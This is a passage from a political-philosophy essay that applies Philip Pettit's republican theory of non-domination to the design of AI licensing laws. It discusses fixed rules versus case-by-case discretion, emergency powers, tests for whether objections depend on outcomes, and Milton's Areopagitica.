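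An everyday score also may not stay constant for twenty years. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that 46% of foreign policy experts expected that only a few actors would still be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected that dozens of states and other groups would. If the majority is right, life with unlicensed developers may come to resemble life with open weights, and an office that licensed only domestic companies would control less and less of the frontier. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. This is a reason to doubt that a licensing office would work as designed, though the experts were judging institutions in general.

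The effect of licensing on the chance of a takeover is the input with the least evidence. The example assumes that licensing cuts this chance from 6% to 3%, and the original comparison depends on that reduction. But the forecasters compared rapid AI progress with slow progress, not licensing with no licensing. Even a perfect estimate of today's risk wouldn't show how much of it a licensing office would remove, or how much the office would add by giving officials more control over AI.

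## Deciding when officials should follow fixed rules rather than recalculate

A legislature that treats non-domination as a goal has to compare arrangements, even if its numbers are rough, but the officials who run the chosen arrangement don't necessarily have to repeat the comparison for every company. A licensing office that did so would refuse a licence whenever refusal seemed likely to reduce total domination. Pettit has argued since the 1980s that someone who wants to promote a good like non-domination often has to give up calculating case by case.

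### Goods that calculation destroys

Consequentialism is a test of which option is right, and people can choose options that pass it without thinking about the test. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, attributes this point to the nineteenth-century utilitarians. John Austin, for example, denied that a lover should kiss his mistress "with an eye to a common weal".

Some reasons for following rules are practical. Calculating takes time, and officials make mistakes or favour their friends. These reasons wouldn't apply to an official who could calculate instantly and perfectly. In "Restrictive Consequentialism" (1986), Pettit and the economist Geoffrey Brennan made the stronger argument that some benefits are available only to agents who restrict their own calculating. Friendship is an example. Someone who helps a friend move house only after working out whether helping would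 be best for the world isn't acting as a friend.

In *The consequentialist can recognise rights* (1988), Pettit applied this reasoning to rights. A right against an official rules out certain treatment even when that treatment would do more good. A consequentialist, who always cares about results, can still grant such a right if the good they want to promote is people's security against one another's power. If an official will leave someone alone only while doing so has the best results, that person is at the official's mercy, which was Saenz's complaint about promotion. Making that person secure requires taking away the official's option of recalculating, so a consequentialist who wants as much of this security as possible has reason to give people rights that officials can't take back.

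The formula for total domination can help decide when to bind officials to fixed rules. Suppose that 2,000 people work for companies that need licences over a five-year period, and that an unjustified refusal would damage an important liberty with a severity of 0.5. If the office may depart from its criteria whenever it thinks best, *u* is 0.9. If the criteria bind it and applicants can appeal, *u* is 0.2. The freedom to recalculate therefore raises *u* by 0.7 and adds 2,000 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 5 = 3,500 units of domination, whether or not the office ever uses it. If breaking the criteria would remove domination elsewhere in only one case in those five years, and would remove only 200 units, the legislature should bind the office. If it would remove 10,000 units in that case, the legislature would have reason to leave some room for exceptions. For someone who promotes non-domination, how strict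 the rules should be depends on facts like these.

### Sentencing without an upper limit

Pettit and Braithwaite had to defend a version of this argument after they published *Not Just Deserts*. Critics doubted that courts trying to promote dominion would have any reason to treat offenders fairly. Ashworth and von Hirsch, in *Desert and the Three Rs* (1993), observed that there are probably more victims than offenders, so adding up everyone's dominion would favour harsh punishment. Harsh sentences might make the public feel safer even if they prevented no crime, and they wouldn't frighten most people, who don't expect a court to convict them of a violent or sexual offence.

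In *The Three Rs of Republican Sentencing*, Pettit and Braithwaite (1994) replied that promoting dominion doesn't give courts a "licence-to-optimise". If judges could impose any sentence they liked, everyone they convicted, including by mistake, would be at their mercy and later at the mercy of prison staff. Any citizen could be convicted, so the absence of limits would make everyone less free, even if most were unlikely ever to appear in court. Pettit and Braithwaite therefore want strict upper limits on sentences. They also want a sentence to restore the assurance that people had before the crime, because this aim gives judges a stopping point, while aiming for "as much assurance as possible" would not.

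The reply is hard to reconcile with Pettit's later treatment of possible domination. An unconstrained judge would have complete power over convicts today, but would gain it over a particular innocent person only if a court convicted them. If this possibility counts in proportion to its probability, the critics' arithmetic still matters.

The reply is also weaker for AI licensing. Any citizen might face a criminal charge, but hardly anyone will apply to release a frontier model, so voters could give an office unlimited power over a few hundred founders and engineers at almost no risk to themselves. Someone who looked only at the total might accept this if the office did enough good elsewhere. The better republican reason to protect the engineers is Pettit's demand for adequate and equal security, which they lack if they alone are subject to an official's unchecked power.

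An upper limit doesn't prevent all domination either, because officials may still have wide discretion beneath it. Ashworth and von Hirsch imagine two offenders. One commits a minor crime but is poor and defiant and has a vindictive victim. The other commits a more serious crime but apologises quickly, can pay compensation, and has a forgiving victim. They argue that the first offender would be treated more harshly under Pettit's principles. Pettit and Braithwaite deny that fairness requires equal punishment for similar crimes, since what it takes to put things right can vary. This view has some merit in sentencing, but it would be dangerous in licensing, because a company that flattered the office could expect a smaller penalty than one that criticised it. A licensing law should therefore base penalties on the breach and the developer's record of breaches, and disregard the developer's attitude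 to the office.

### What a licensing law would settle in advance

Suppose a legislature has compared the four arrangements of control and chosen accountable licensing. It publishes criteria, such as a maximum score on tests of how much a model helps with cyberattacks and a minimum standard for protecting its weights from theft. Any applicant who meets the criteria gets a licence. The licensing office may not refuse a qualifying company because it thinks the company is becoming too powerful, even if the office is right. If company size matters, the legislature can write a limit into the criteria that applies to every applicant.

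The office still has to use judgement, for instance about whether a developer ran the tests properly. But it judges whether the model meets the criteria, not whether the world would be better off without the model. If the criteria were vague, for instance if the law required only "acceptable risk", the office would have to redo the whole calculation for each applicant.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they may consider |
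|---|---|---|
| Whether to license AI at all | The legislature, when it passes or renews the law | Total domination, equal protection, safety and cost |
| What the criteria should be | The legislature, for future applications | The same |
| Whether a model meets the criteria | The licensing office | Evidence about the criteria |
| Whether to refuse a model that meets them | Nobody | Closed |
| Whether a refusal was lawful | A court | The criteria, the evidence and the procedure |

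A deadline stops the office from vetoing a model by never answering. If the office has 90 days to decide, the law must also specify what happens on day 91. Granting the licence automatically would give companies a reason to swamp the office with paperwork, and might let a dangerous model through because the office was short-staffed. Refusing it automatically would again let the office veto a model by not answering. It would be safer to send the application to an independent panel with the power to decide it within a few weeks.

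The office should give written reasons that refer to the criteria, and it should not be allowed to defend a refusal in court on grounds it thought of later. The court then checks whether the applicant qualified, without repeating the legislature's comparison. The law should also specify the consequence if officials skip a step. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the appeals court treated any error in giving late notice as harmless. A licensing law could avoid that result by voiding any refusal made without prior notice.

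An expiry date, perhaps five years after the law takes effect, obliges the legislature to compare the arrangements again. Pettit and Braithwaite hold that if punishing an act would always reduce dominion more than the act itself does, the state should stop treating it as a crime. Likewise, a legislature that found licensing did more harm than good should let it lapse. Until then, an official who reached the same conclusion should keep applying the criteria. The law could exempt some provisions from expiry, such as a right for users to appeal when a developer closes their accounts. If that right lapsed by accident, users would be back under the developer's unchecked power.

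### When breaking the rule would clearly do better

Suppose a company meets every criterion for a licence, but the director of the office has strong evidence that its owner will use the model to gain power over thousands of small businesses. No other law forbids this. Refusing the licence would clearly leave less domination in total.

Critics argue that rule-following consequentialists have no good answer here. If the director refuses the licence, applicants never had the security that the rules were supposed to give them. If he grants it, he seems to care more about the rule than about the freedom it serves, which the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart called "rule worship". Critics say he is then in effect treating the rule as a constraint.

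In *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, Pettit accepts that it is often possible for someone to promote a value best by failing to honour it. For example, the best way to get parents to look after their children may be to campaign so tirelessly that one neglects one's own. But he also says that consequentialism leaves open which decision-making habits people should adopt. A director who follows the criteria because a binding rule makes people freer has a different reason from one who thinks breaking it would be wrong whatever the results. When the legislature reconsidered the law, someone who promotes non-domination would give the office more discretion if this reduced domination overall, while a believer in the constraint would not let it hold unchecked power on any terms.

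This explains why the director can keep the rule without believing in constraints, but not what he should do when the stakes become very high. Pettit answers with a model of *standby control*. People can let a disposition such as friendship guide them without checking its results each time, while remaining ready to reconsider if they notice a "red flag". For example, someone who would normally help a friend move apartments would reconsider if the friend wanted help moving a body. Bernard Williams had objected that anyone who keeps watch for exceptions has "one thought too many" to be a real friend. Pettit replies that people can notice a red flag without looking for one in every case.

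Standby control is a sensible model for a friend, but it is risky for a director. If he decides what counts as a red flag, applicants have to worry about what he will see as one, and they are at his mercy again. It would be better for the director to follow the criteria and for somebody else to decide whether to suspend them. This is compatible with Pettit's theory. He notes that some goods, such as ownership, may ideally require legal constraints as well as good dispositions, though he sets them aside because they depend more on institutions than on any one person's choices. Security against a licensing office is surely a good of this kind. In the example, the director should grant the licence unless an authorized body intervenes, and should tell the legislature at once about the gap in the law.

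The argument is weaker when a director discovers how to refuse the licence unlawfully without anyone finding out. He already has unchecked power over applicants, and his restraint won't free them from it, so preserving their non-domination can't be his reason not to cheat. The 1988 argument gives the legislature a strong reason to close the loophole and the director a reason to report it, but it doesn't clearly give him a reason not to use it once first.

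A believer in constraints can say that cheating would wrong the applicant. In *Types of Intuition*, an essay in the London Review of Books, Thomas Nagel grants that one can more or less plausibly justify strict legal rules by their long-term harms and benefits. But he thinks that violating someone's right seems wrong in itself, not merely because it breaks a socially valuable rule. Pettit can partly answer this, because on his view a protective rule is part of a person's freedom, so an official who defeats it takes something from that person directly. But he can't give this answer where the rule had already failed to protect anyone, as in the case of the secret loophole.

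### Respect as a robust good

Pettit's later book *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) offers the director another reason not to cheat. Pettit argues that people value both the benefits they actually receive from others and being able to count on those benefits if circumstances change. He compares this to an air conditioner, which keeps a room comfortable today and would have done so if the day had been hotter. A *robust good* is one that a person provides only by being disposed to provide some ordinary benefit across a range of possible situations.

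In *A Morality Fit for Humans*, Pettit (2023) adds that the person must act for the right kind of reason. Being faithful to someone means keeping a promise because one made it, and respecting them means letting them make certain decisions because they are autonomous persons. Respect in this sense is one of the consequences a consequentialist should care about, so the director has a reason not to cheat even in secret.

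Pettit also uses this theory to answer the objection that consequentialists must treat one person disrespectfully if this would make enough other people respectful. He questions how it could, since it would have to change those people's dispositions and not just their behaviour. Closing a sixth shop on an invented charge might stop five corrupt inspectors, but it wouldn't make them respect shopkeepers. This reply seems right about respect, but an outside inquiry that suspended the inspectors' powers would still free the shopkeepers from them, whatever the inspectors thought. So the reply doesn't rule out dominating one person to reduce the domination of others.

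Vuko Andrić (2019), in *Consequentialism and Robust Goods*, rejects the theory because it implies "very implausible value judgements". A licensing office can illustrate how such a theory might do this. Suppose two directors make the same correct decisions for ten years. The first would have given in to pressure from a minister and the second would not, but no minister ever applies any. If the second director's steadfastness is a very valuable extra good, a state should accept several wrongly refused licences to get it, although it never changes what happens to anyone. If it is worth only a little, small benefits elsewhere will outweigh it, and its value can't explain why officials should hardly ever give it up for such benefits.

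Republicans might accept the first of these results, since they already think it matters what a powerful person could do. But applicants most need a law that makes the minister's pressure useless, whatever the director's character. A steadfast director with unchecked power would still be only a kind master. The case for binding officials rests on this need for security, so it doesn't depend on Pettit's theory of robust goods. If Andrić is right, Pettit loses his best explanation of why a director shouldn't exploit a loophole, but the legislature still has good reason to close it.

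### When AI changes faster than the criteria

Criteria that suit today's models may soon be outdated. California's law applies only to developers that have used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. This kind of threshold will fail to cover some dangerous models if developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, and it will cover some harmless ones if computing power becomes much cheaper. Legislators also can't list abilities that nobody expects. A licensing law written in 2024 might well have had no criterion for a model that could find unknown weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption.

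Letting the office change its own criteria would be the quickest solution, but it would give the office what Pettit calls discretionary power and leave applicants dependent on its goodwill. Leaving every change to the legislature would avoid this, but it might take years and tempt officials to use other powers in the meantime, as they did with the export controls on Anthropic's models. A law with no emergency provision may therefore bind officials less than a law that includes a narrow one and forbids them to use other statutes for the same purpose.

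In an emergency, a consul of the Roman republic could appoint a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator served for at most six months and could not decide for himself that an emergency existed. Machiavelli admired the arrangement for these limits, but it stopped protecting freedom once Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life.

A licensing law could separate the same roles. If the office found a serious danger that the criteria missed, it could ask a judge with security clearance to halt a particular release for thirty days. If no judge were available, it could order a three-day halt on its own. The halt would end unless the office produced new evidence or the legislature changed the criteria. This power would have temporarily stopped the owner in the earlier example, provided the legislature had listed that kind of danger as grounds for a halt. It would still give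 officials some discretion, but much less than a power to stop work for sixty days without reasons or review.

Lasting changes need a slower procedure. The office could propose new criteria, publish its evidence, and allow two months for objections. The new criteria would apply to everyone, though only to later applications, and would lapse after a year unless the legislature confirmed them. Developers and users should be able to propose changes too, because an office has little incentive to point out that its criteria have become too strict. The legislature could also specify in advance some findings that would require a review, such as independent testers finding that a model too small to need a licence was as good at cyberattacks as the licensed ones.

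Changing the rules shouldn't be too easy. If the legislature rewrote them every month, developers would once again be free only while the latest calculation came out in their favour. A legislature that votes in public on rules for everybody is harder to turn against one critic than a single official is, but companies still need the criteria to stay the same long enough to train a model and apply for a licence. Officials should withdraw an existing licence only on grounds that were in the law when they granted it.

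No procedure will cover every case. An official may one day have to choose between obeying the criteria and preventing a takeover within hours, and someone who promotes non-domination could hardly tell the official to obey. But the official could break the rule openly, report it the same day, and then face a court, which might convict or excuse him. A real prospect of punishment keeps *u* low even if officials sometimes break the rule. Applicants would lose this protection if courts came to excuse such breaches routinely.

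## Testing whether an objection to AI licensing is independent of outcomes

Someone who objects to AI licensing on grounds of non-domination may also say that its results don't matter, because unchecked power is bad in itself. This can mean that the objection is *independent of use*, meaning it holds however well officials exercise their power, or that it is *independent of comparison*, meaning it holds even when every alternative to licensing leaves more domination in total.

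Joseph Priestley made an objection of the first kind in 1769, when he argued that the American colonists were in a condition of servitude although Britain governed them lightly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, the power that could make them pay one penny could also make them pay "the last penny they have". His objection would apply even if Parliament had asked for only a penny. But suppose a harsher empire would have conquered the colonies as soon as Britain left, and ruled them without any check. Priestley's point about Britain would still be true, but it wouldn't settle whether the colonists should seek independence.

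If non-domination is a goal, people under a licensing regime should stay in it for as long as leaving would put them under more unchecked power. On this reading, an objection to licensing doesn't depend on how officials use their power, but it does depend on how licensing compares with the alternatives. A licensing director's good record doesn't reduce total domination if he could refuse the next applicant at will, but his power is only part of that total. Objectors who rightly say "I don't have to show that officials will abuse this power" can easily conclude that they don't have to show that the alternatives are better either, which doesn't follow.

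### A question for the objector

Asking whether someone would withdraw an objection if licensing were proven to halve total domination helps to distinguish objections that depend on outcomes from those that don't. For example, the total might fall from 1,000 units to 500, with domination by officials rising from 100 to 200 and domination by developers and users falling from 900 to 300.

Withdrawing the objection means no longer opposing the law, even if the objector still dislikes the officials' power. If the objector would withdraw, the objection depends on comparing the law with its alternatives. If not, the objection may be independent of that comparison, or the objector may be worried about how the law distributes domination, since Pettit's egalitarian constraint applies whatever the total amount of domination. To set that worry aside, suppose also that the law treats nobody as special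 and leaves fewer people without adequate protection than any alternative would.

Some people will reply that licensing could never halve domination. They may be right, but this reply suggests that their objection depends on a prediction about what licensing would do.

### Refusal at will

Suppose the objector complains that officials could refuse a licence at will. This complaint clearly applies to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. The bill would prohibit superintelligence outright and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown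 That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the agency's head would have total authority to define "advanced" and could move the threshold as the technology developed. A company might then need a permit for work that had not required one a month earlier.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly complains that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval under the American government's voluntary testing programme.

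The complaint assumes that the power is unchecked and that it affects important choices. In the 2026 paper, Pettit says that the domination of a choice may always be "pro tanto bad", meaning bad as far as it goes. He considers it undoubtedly objectionable only when it leaves a person insecure in their basic liberties. A power to delay a product launch may not have that effect. The bill's penalties come closer to it. Wilkins reports that they include banning individual employees from working in the industry for ten years. If an official could impose such a ban without going to court, engineers would have good reason to defer to that official.

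Evidence of effective checks, such as courts that regularly overturn bad refusals, defeats this objection, but a record of fair decisions doesn't. A different design might also defeat it. According to SmarterX, Dean Ball, who wrote *What Should Be Done*, wants government-certified auditors to check each developer against its own published safety framework, instead of having officials approve each model. Officials could then no longer refuse individual releases. However, auditors who could fail a company at will would have much the same power, and a developer that writes its own framework keeps a good deal of discretionary power over everyone else.

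Someone who treats non-domination as a goal should withdraw this objection if licensing would halve total domination, since that total already includes the officials' power over applicants. That person can cite Pettit for the claim that this power makes applicants less free even if officials never use it, but not for the conclusion that the legislature must reject the law.

A different objector says that the state may not put anyone under such power, no matter what doing so would prevent. This objection depends on the constraint reading, which needs a justification, such as Kant's idea that each person has an innate right to independence. The objector would not withdraw the objection, whatever the estimate of total domination. The objector can't cite Pettit in support, because he rejected the constraint reading in 1997.

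Even so, evidence of effective judicial review can defeat this objection, because officials would then lack the power the objector condemns. The objection can also be tested for consistency. Suppose the objector accepts that aviation officials may ground an aircraft with as much discretion as the licensing office would have. The objector must then explain why the two cases differ or oppose the aviation officials' power too. The objector could answer that passengers would otherwise die, but then whether the power is permissible depends on what it prevents.

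### Forecasts and rules

The objection that licensing will increase domination overall is the easiest to classify, because it depends on outcomes. If licensing would halve total domination, its supporters should withdraw the objection, since their forecast would be wrong. They can cite Pettit for judging licensing by its effect on total domination, but not for the forecast itself, which depends on how much unchecked power would remain with and without licensing.

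This objection depends partly on how officials use their power. Treating applicants kindly does not reduce the officials' own power, but officials who inspect developers carefully may remove far more of the developers' power than officials who barely read the applications.

A more complicated objection is that officials abuse this kind of power so often that the law should prohibit it by rule. This objection can sound as absolute as the constraint reading. Its supporters might answer the withdrawal question by saying that they wouldn't give way, because governments can always produce a study showing that some new power would do good.

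That can be a sensible policy. Suppose a legislature considers 100 new powers, of which 20 would each remove 500 units of domination and 80 would each add 500. Its analysts recommend 80% of the good ones but also 30% of the bad ones. If the legislature followed their recommendations, it would adopt 16 good powers and 24 bad ones, adding 4,000 units overall. It would do better to reject all 100, even though it would have a favourable study for each of the 40 it adopted.

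If the analysts made that mistake with only 10% of the bad powers, the legislature would adopt 8 of them along with the 16 good ones and would remove 4,000 units overall, so the blanket rule would do harm. The objector may therefore reasonably ignore an ordinary favourable study, but should drop the objection if there is proof, or if methods are reliable enough to make case-by-case decisions better than the rule.

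This objection depends on how officials use such powers as well as on comparison, since it would fail if they rarely abused them. Its supporters also have to say which powers are "of this kind", because the record of China's approval process for chatbots might support a ban while the record of medicine regulators might not. There are too few cases of frontier AI licensing in democracies to estimate a rate of abuse. Pettit's 1988 argument supports adopting strict rules to serve a goal, but it doesn't show that officials abuse licences often enough to justify this rule.

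### A state without popular control

The last of the five objections is that the state lacks the popular control it needs to impose licensing. This objection does not depend on how the state uses its licensing power, since Pettit thinks that even good laws from an uncontrolled ruler leave people dependent on that ruler's benevolence.

This objection may apply to more than licensing. The same legislature makes the contract and trade-secret laws that developers rely on. If it is under too little popular control to license AI, it is presumably under too little to enforce those laws either, and the developers' position is then no more legitimate than the licensing office's.

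The objection works better against licences imposed without a vote of the legislature. Congress had not voted for a permit system when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, a move the Center for American Progress calls "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". A statute debated and passed in public would answer much of this complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further conditions that republicans want officials to meet: they should give reasons that the public can debate, everyone should have an equal opportunity to contest their decisions, and impartial bodies should hear those challenges. Evidence that a licensing office met these conditions would count against the objection.

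If Simpson is right that a people able to control its government could also dominate any individual, popular control would only replace one source of domination with another. Kolodny adds that the people wouldn't even have to act, since they could stop restraining the state and let it persecute someone for them. Pettit answers that having a joint plan to do something doesn't give people a joint plan to stop. Drivers jointly follow the rules of the road and so can avoid collisions, but they have no joint plan to abandon those rules. This is a fair reply to the claim that the people already hold such a power as a group. It is less reassuring for an unpopular minority, because voters can lose interest in the minority's rights one by one, without any plan, and officials would then dominate the minority even if the people did not.

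People who want popular control in order to reduce domination should withdraw this objection, because the 200 units of domination by officials already include power that the public doesn't control. They should keep it if they think no gain in justice can make up for a loss of legitimacy. Pettit requires popular control but leaves open which view of its purpose is right.

| Objection | Assumes | What could defeat it | Independent of use? | Withdraw if the total halves? | Can Pettit be cited? |
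|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials could refuse at will | The power is unchecked and affects important choices | Effective appeals, or a redesign | Yes | Yes, on the goal reading | For the complaint, but not for rejecting the law |
| The state may not put anyone under such power | Each person has a claim that others' gains can't override | Proof that the power is checked, or a failure of consistency | Yes | No | No |
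| Licensing will increase domination overall | A forecast about every source of domination | A better forecast | In part | Yes | For the standard, but not for the forecast |
| Officials abuse such powers too often | A high rate of abuse and unreliable case-by-case judgement | A low rate of abuse, or reliable ways to pick out good powers | No | Yes, if the proof is reliable | For adopting strict rules, but not for the rate of abuse |
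| The state lacks popular control | Control is inadequate, and licensing especially needs it | Fair elections, public reasons and open appeals | Yes | Only if popular control is part of the goal | For the requirement, but not for its priority |

### Between a goal and an absolute ban

Few people would keep a constraint regardless of the consequences. An objector could, like Nozick, leave room for an exception and say that the state may not dominate anyone except to prevent a catastrophe. Below that threshold, the objection wouldn't depend on comparing outcomes. The objector would keep the objection even if licensing reduced total domination from 1,000 to 500 units, but might withdraw it if licensing prevented a dictatorship.

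If the constraint has an exception for catastrophes, it may lapse in the cases people disagree about, because preventing catastrophes is one of the main reasons to license AI. Suppose licensing would cut the chance of an AI-assisted takeover by three percentage points. If the exception covers only catastrophes that are nearly certain, the constraint still forbids licensing. If it covers any large expected loss, a three-point cut in the risk that a whole country loses its freedom may be enough to trigger it, and the objector must estimate probabilities again.

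Anthropic has proposed a law roughly like this. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the company's draft would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics said it would let technology firms dictate how many deaths are acceptable. Requiring risks to be imminent might also prevent officials from acting against a developer that was gaining power slowly. The proposal doesn't show that Anthropic believes in a moral constraint, since a company could also defend such a limit by its results. But it does show that an objector has to specify how bad, how likely and how soon the catastrophe must be, and who decides. If an official can declare a catastrophe at will, the exception creates the unchecked power that the constraint was meant to rule out.

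Another middle position requires the state to minimise public domination, meaning domination by officials, and to consider private domination only to break ties. A supporter of this view would still object to licensing in the example, because it raises public domination from 100 to 200, and the 600 units of private domination it removes can't offset that increase. But they would support licensing if it replaced a larger unpublished power over developers with a smaller published one. Their objection is independent of how much private domination licensing prevents, but it still depends on how much public domination the alternatives involve.

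Few republicans would accept the consequences of strict priority. Every real police force has some discretion that nobody fully controls, so a state could reduce public domination by abolishing its police. Strict priority seems to require this even if gangs then took over. A more plausible view gives public domination extra weight. In the example, licensing adds 100 units of public domination and removes 600 units of private domination, so someone who still opposes the law has to treat a unit of public domination as more than six times as bad as a unit of private domination. They might defend such a weight, perhaps because people can leave a company more easily than a country. But they would still have to withdraw the objection if the evidence showed that licensing removes enough private domination to outweigh the public domination it adds.

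Someone can also stop opposing the law and still have a complaint. An engineer might agree that Parliament was right to create the licensing office and still resent being at the director's mercy. This complaint doesn't depend on comparing the engineer's position with that of the many people the law frees, because their freedom doesn't make the engineer any freer. The verdict on the law still depends on that comparison.

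This position has practical consequences. If the engineer's complaint is still valid, the state must do more than prove that total domination fell. It should explain why no milder power would do, keep looking for one, and perhaps compensate people whose work it halts. Pettit's view allows for this, since calling domination bad as far as it goes implies that it remains bad even when outweighed. A Kantian would go further and say that the law wrongs the engineer, which someone who only promotes non-domination need not accept.

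### Milton's twenty licensing forges

A much older licensing law shows how an objector can mix these arguments. On 14 June 1643, during the English Civil War, Parliament ordered that nobody print a book until an appointed licenser had approved it. In the order, which the Internet History Sourcebooks Project reproduces, Parliament complained of "false forged, scandalous, seditious, libellous, and unlicensed" papers. The poet John Milton supported Parliament in the war but opposed the order. According to Bridwell Library's *Milton, Areopagitica*, church authorities had made sure he was refused a licence for an essay in favour of divorce, and he published his protest against the order unlicensed. It appeared in November 1644 (Jebb 1918, *Milton and Freedom of Speech*).

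The best-known argument in Milton's *Areopagitica* concerns results. Solomon's *History Speaks* presents it as the classic case for a marketplace of ideas, where truth emerges through "a free and open encounter". That argument would fail if lies usually won. But Milton also objects to the licenser's power itself. He compares licensing to the servitude that the Philistines of the Bible imposed when they forbade the Israelites to sharpen their own tools. English writers, he says, must take theirs to "twenty licensing forges". This objection would hold even if the licensers approved every book the same day, free of charge, so it doesn't depend on how they use their power. Milton makes a similar objection through an imaginary reader, who tells a bookseller, "The State shall be my governors, but not my critics".

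Milton also objects that licensing is an indignity, however the licenser uses his power. He thinks it insults a grown writer who has never offended to need a "tutor and examiner", as if he were still at school. This objection isn't quite about domination, because a licenser who followed strict rules and answered to a court would dominate nobody but would still insult the writer. Adding appeals therefore wouldn't answer it. But an opponent of AI licensing who borrows the argument has to show that requiring a licence to release a model expresses the same contempt. That seems doubtful, since requiring an aircraft to be inspected doesn't insult its engineers.

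Milton says that even an unusually judicious licenser would be "a great jeopardy of the next succession". He could be forecasting that a worse licenser will probably follow, or complaining about the licenser's power because writers shouldn't have to depend on who gets the job.

Most of the remaining arguments are about results, and several are easy to recognise in the debate over AI:

- Licensing doesn't work. An illegal royalist paper still appears every week, and Milton compares the licensers to a man who tried to pen in crows by shutting his park gate.
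- It attracts bad officials. Nobody of ability would want to read dull manuscripts all day, so the job will go to the ignorant, the lazy or the greedy.
- It slows improvement. An author who thinks of a dozen changes while the book is at the press must go back to the licenser each time, much as a developer might have to with each update to a model.
- It serves established businesses. Milton suspects that booksellers with monopolies helped to get the order passed, which is an early allegation of regulatory capture.
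- It discourages learning. He recalls meeting Galileo, a prisoner of the Inquisition, and hearing Italian scholars lament that nothing was now written there but "flattery and fustian".

Each of these would lose its force if licensing turned out to work well, but Milton's objection to the forges would not. Concluding that no amount of freedom elsewhere could justify the forges takes a further premise, which *Areopagitica* doesn't supply. Milton even gives something like an exchange rate when he says that God values the growth of one virtuous person "more than the restraint of ten vicious". He is weighing virtue rather than domination, but even a steep ratio allows trade-offs that a ban would rule out.

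He also accepts some powers over books. He approves of an earlier order that required printers to register their names, and he is content to let "the fire and the executioner" deal with harmful books after they appear. This resembles a policy of registering AI developers and punishing them for harm, without requiring them to get permission first. But if officials can decide at will which books are harmful, printers still have good reason to fear them. Punishment afterwards also suits books better than open-weight models, which nobody can recall, and it is useless against someone who has already taken over the courts.

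Milton also would not extend tolerance to "popery", on the ground that Catholicism destroys all other religions and civil governments. In effect, he abandons his principle when he expects a catastrophe, and he withholds its protection from the people his readers already feared most. In 1651, he served as a licenser himself, approving issues of the government's newsbook *Mercurius Politicus*. He may have changed his mind by then or treated the job as a formality, so this is only weak evidence that he had never thought licensing wrong in all circumstances.
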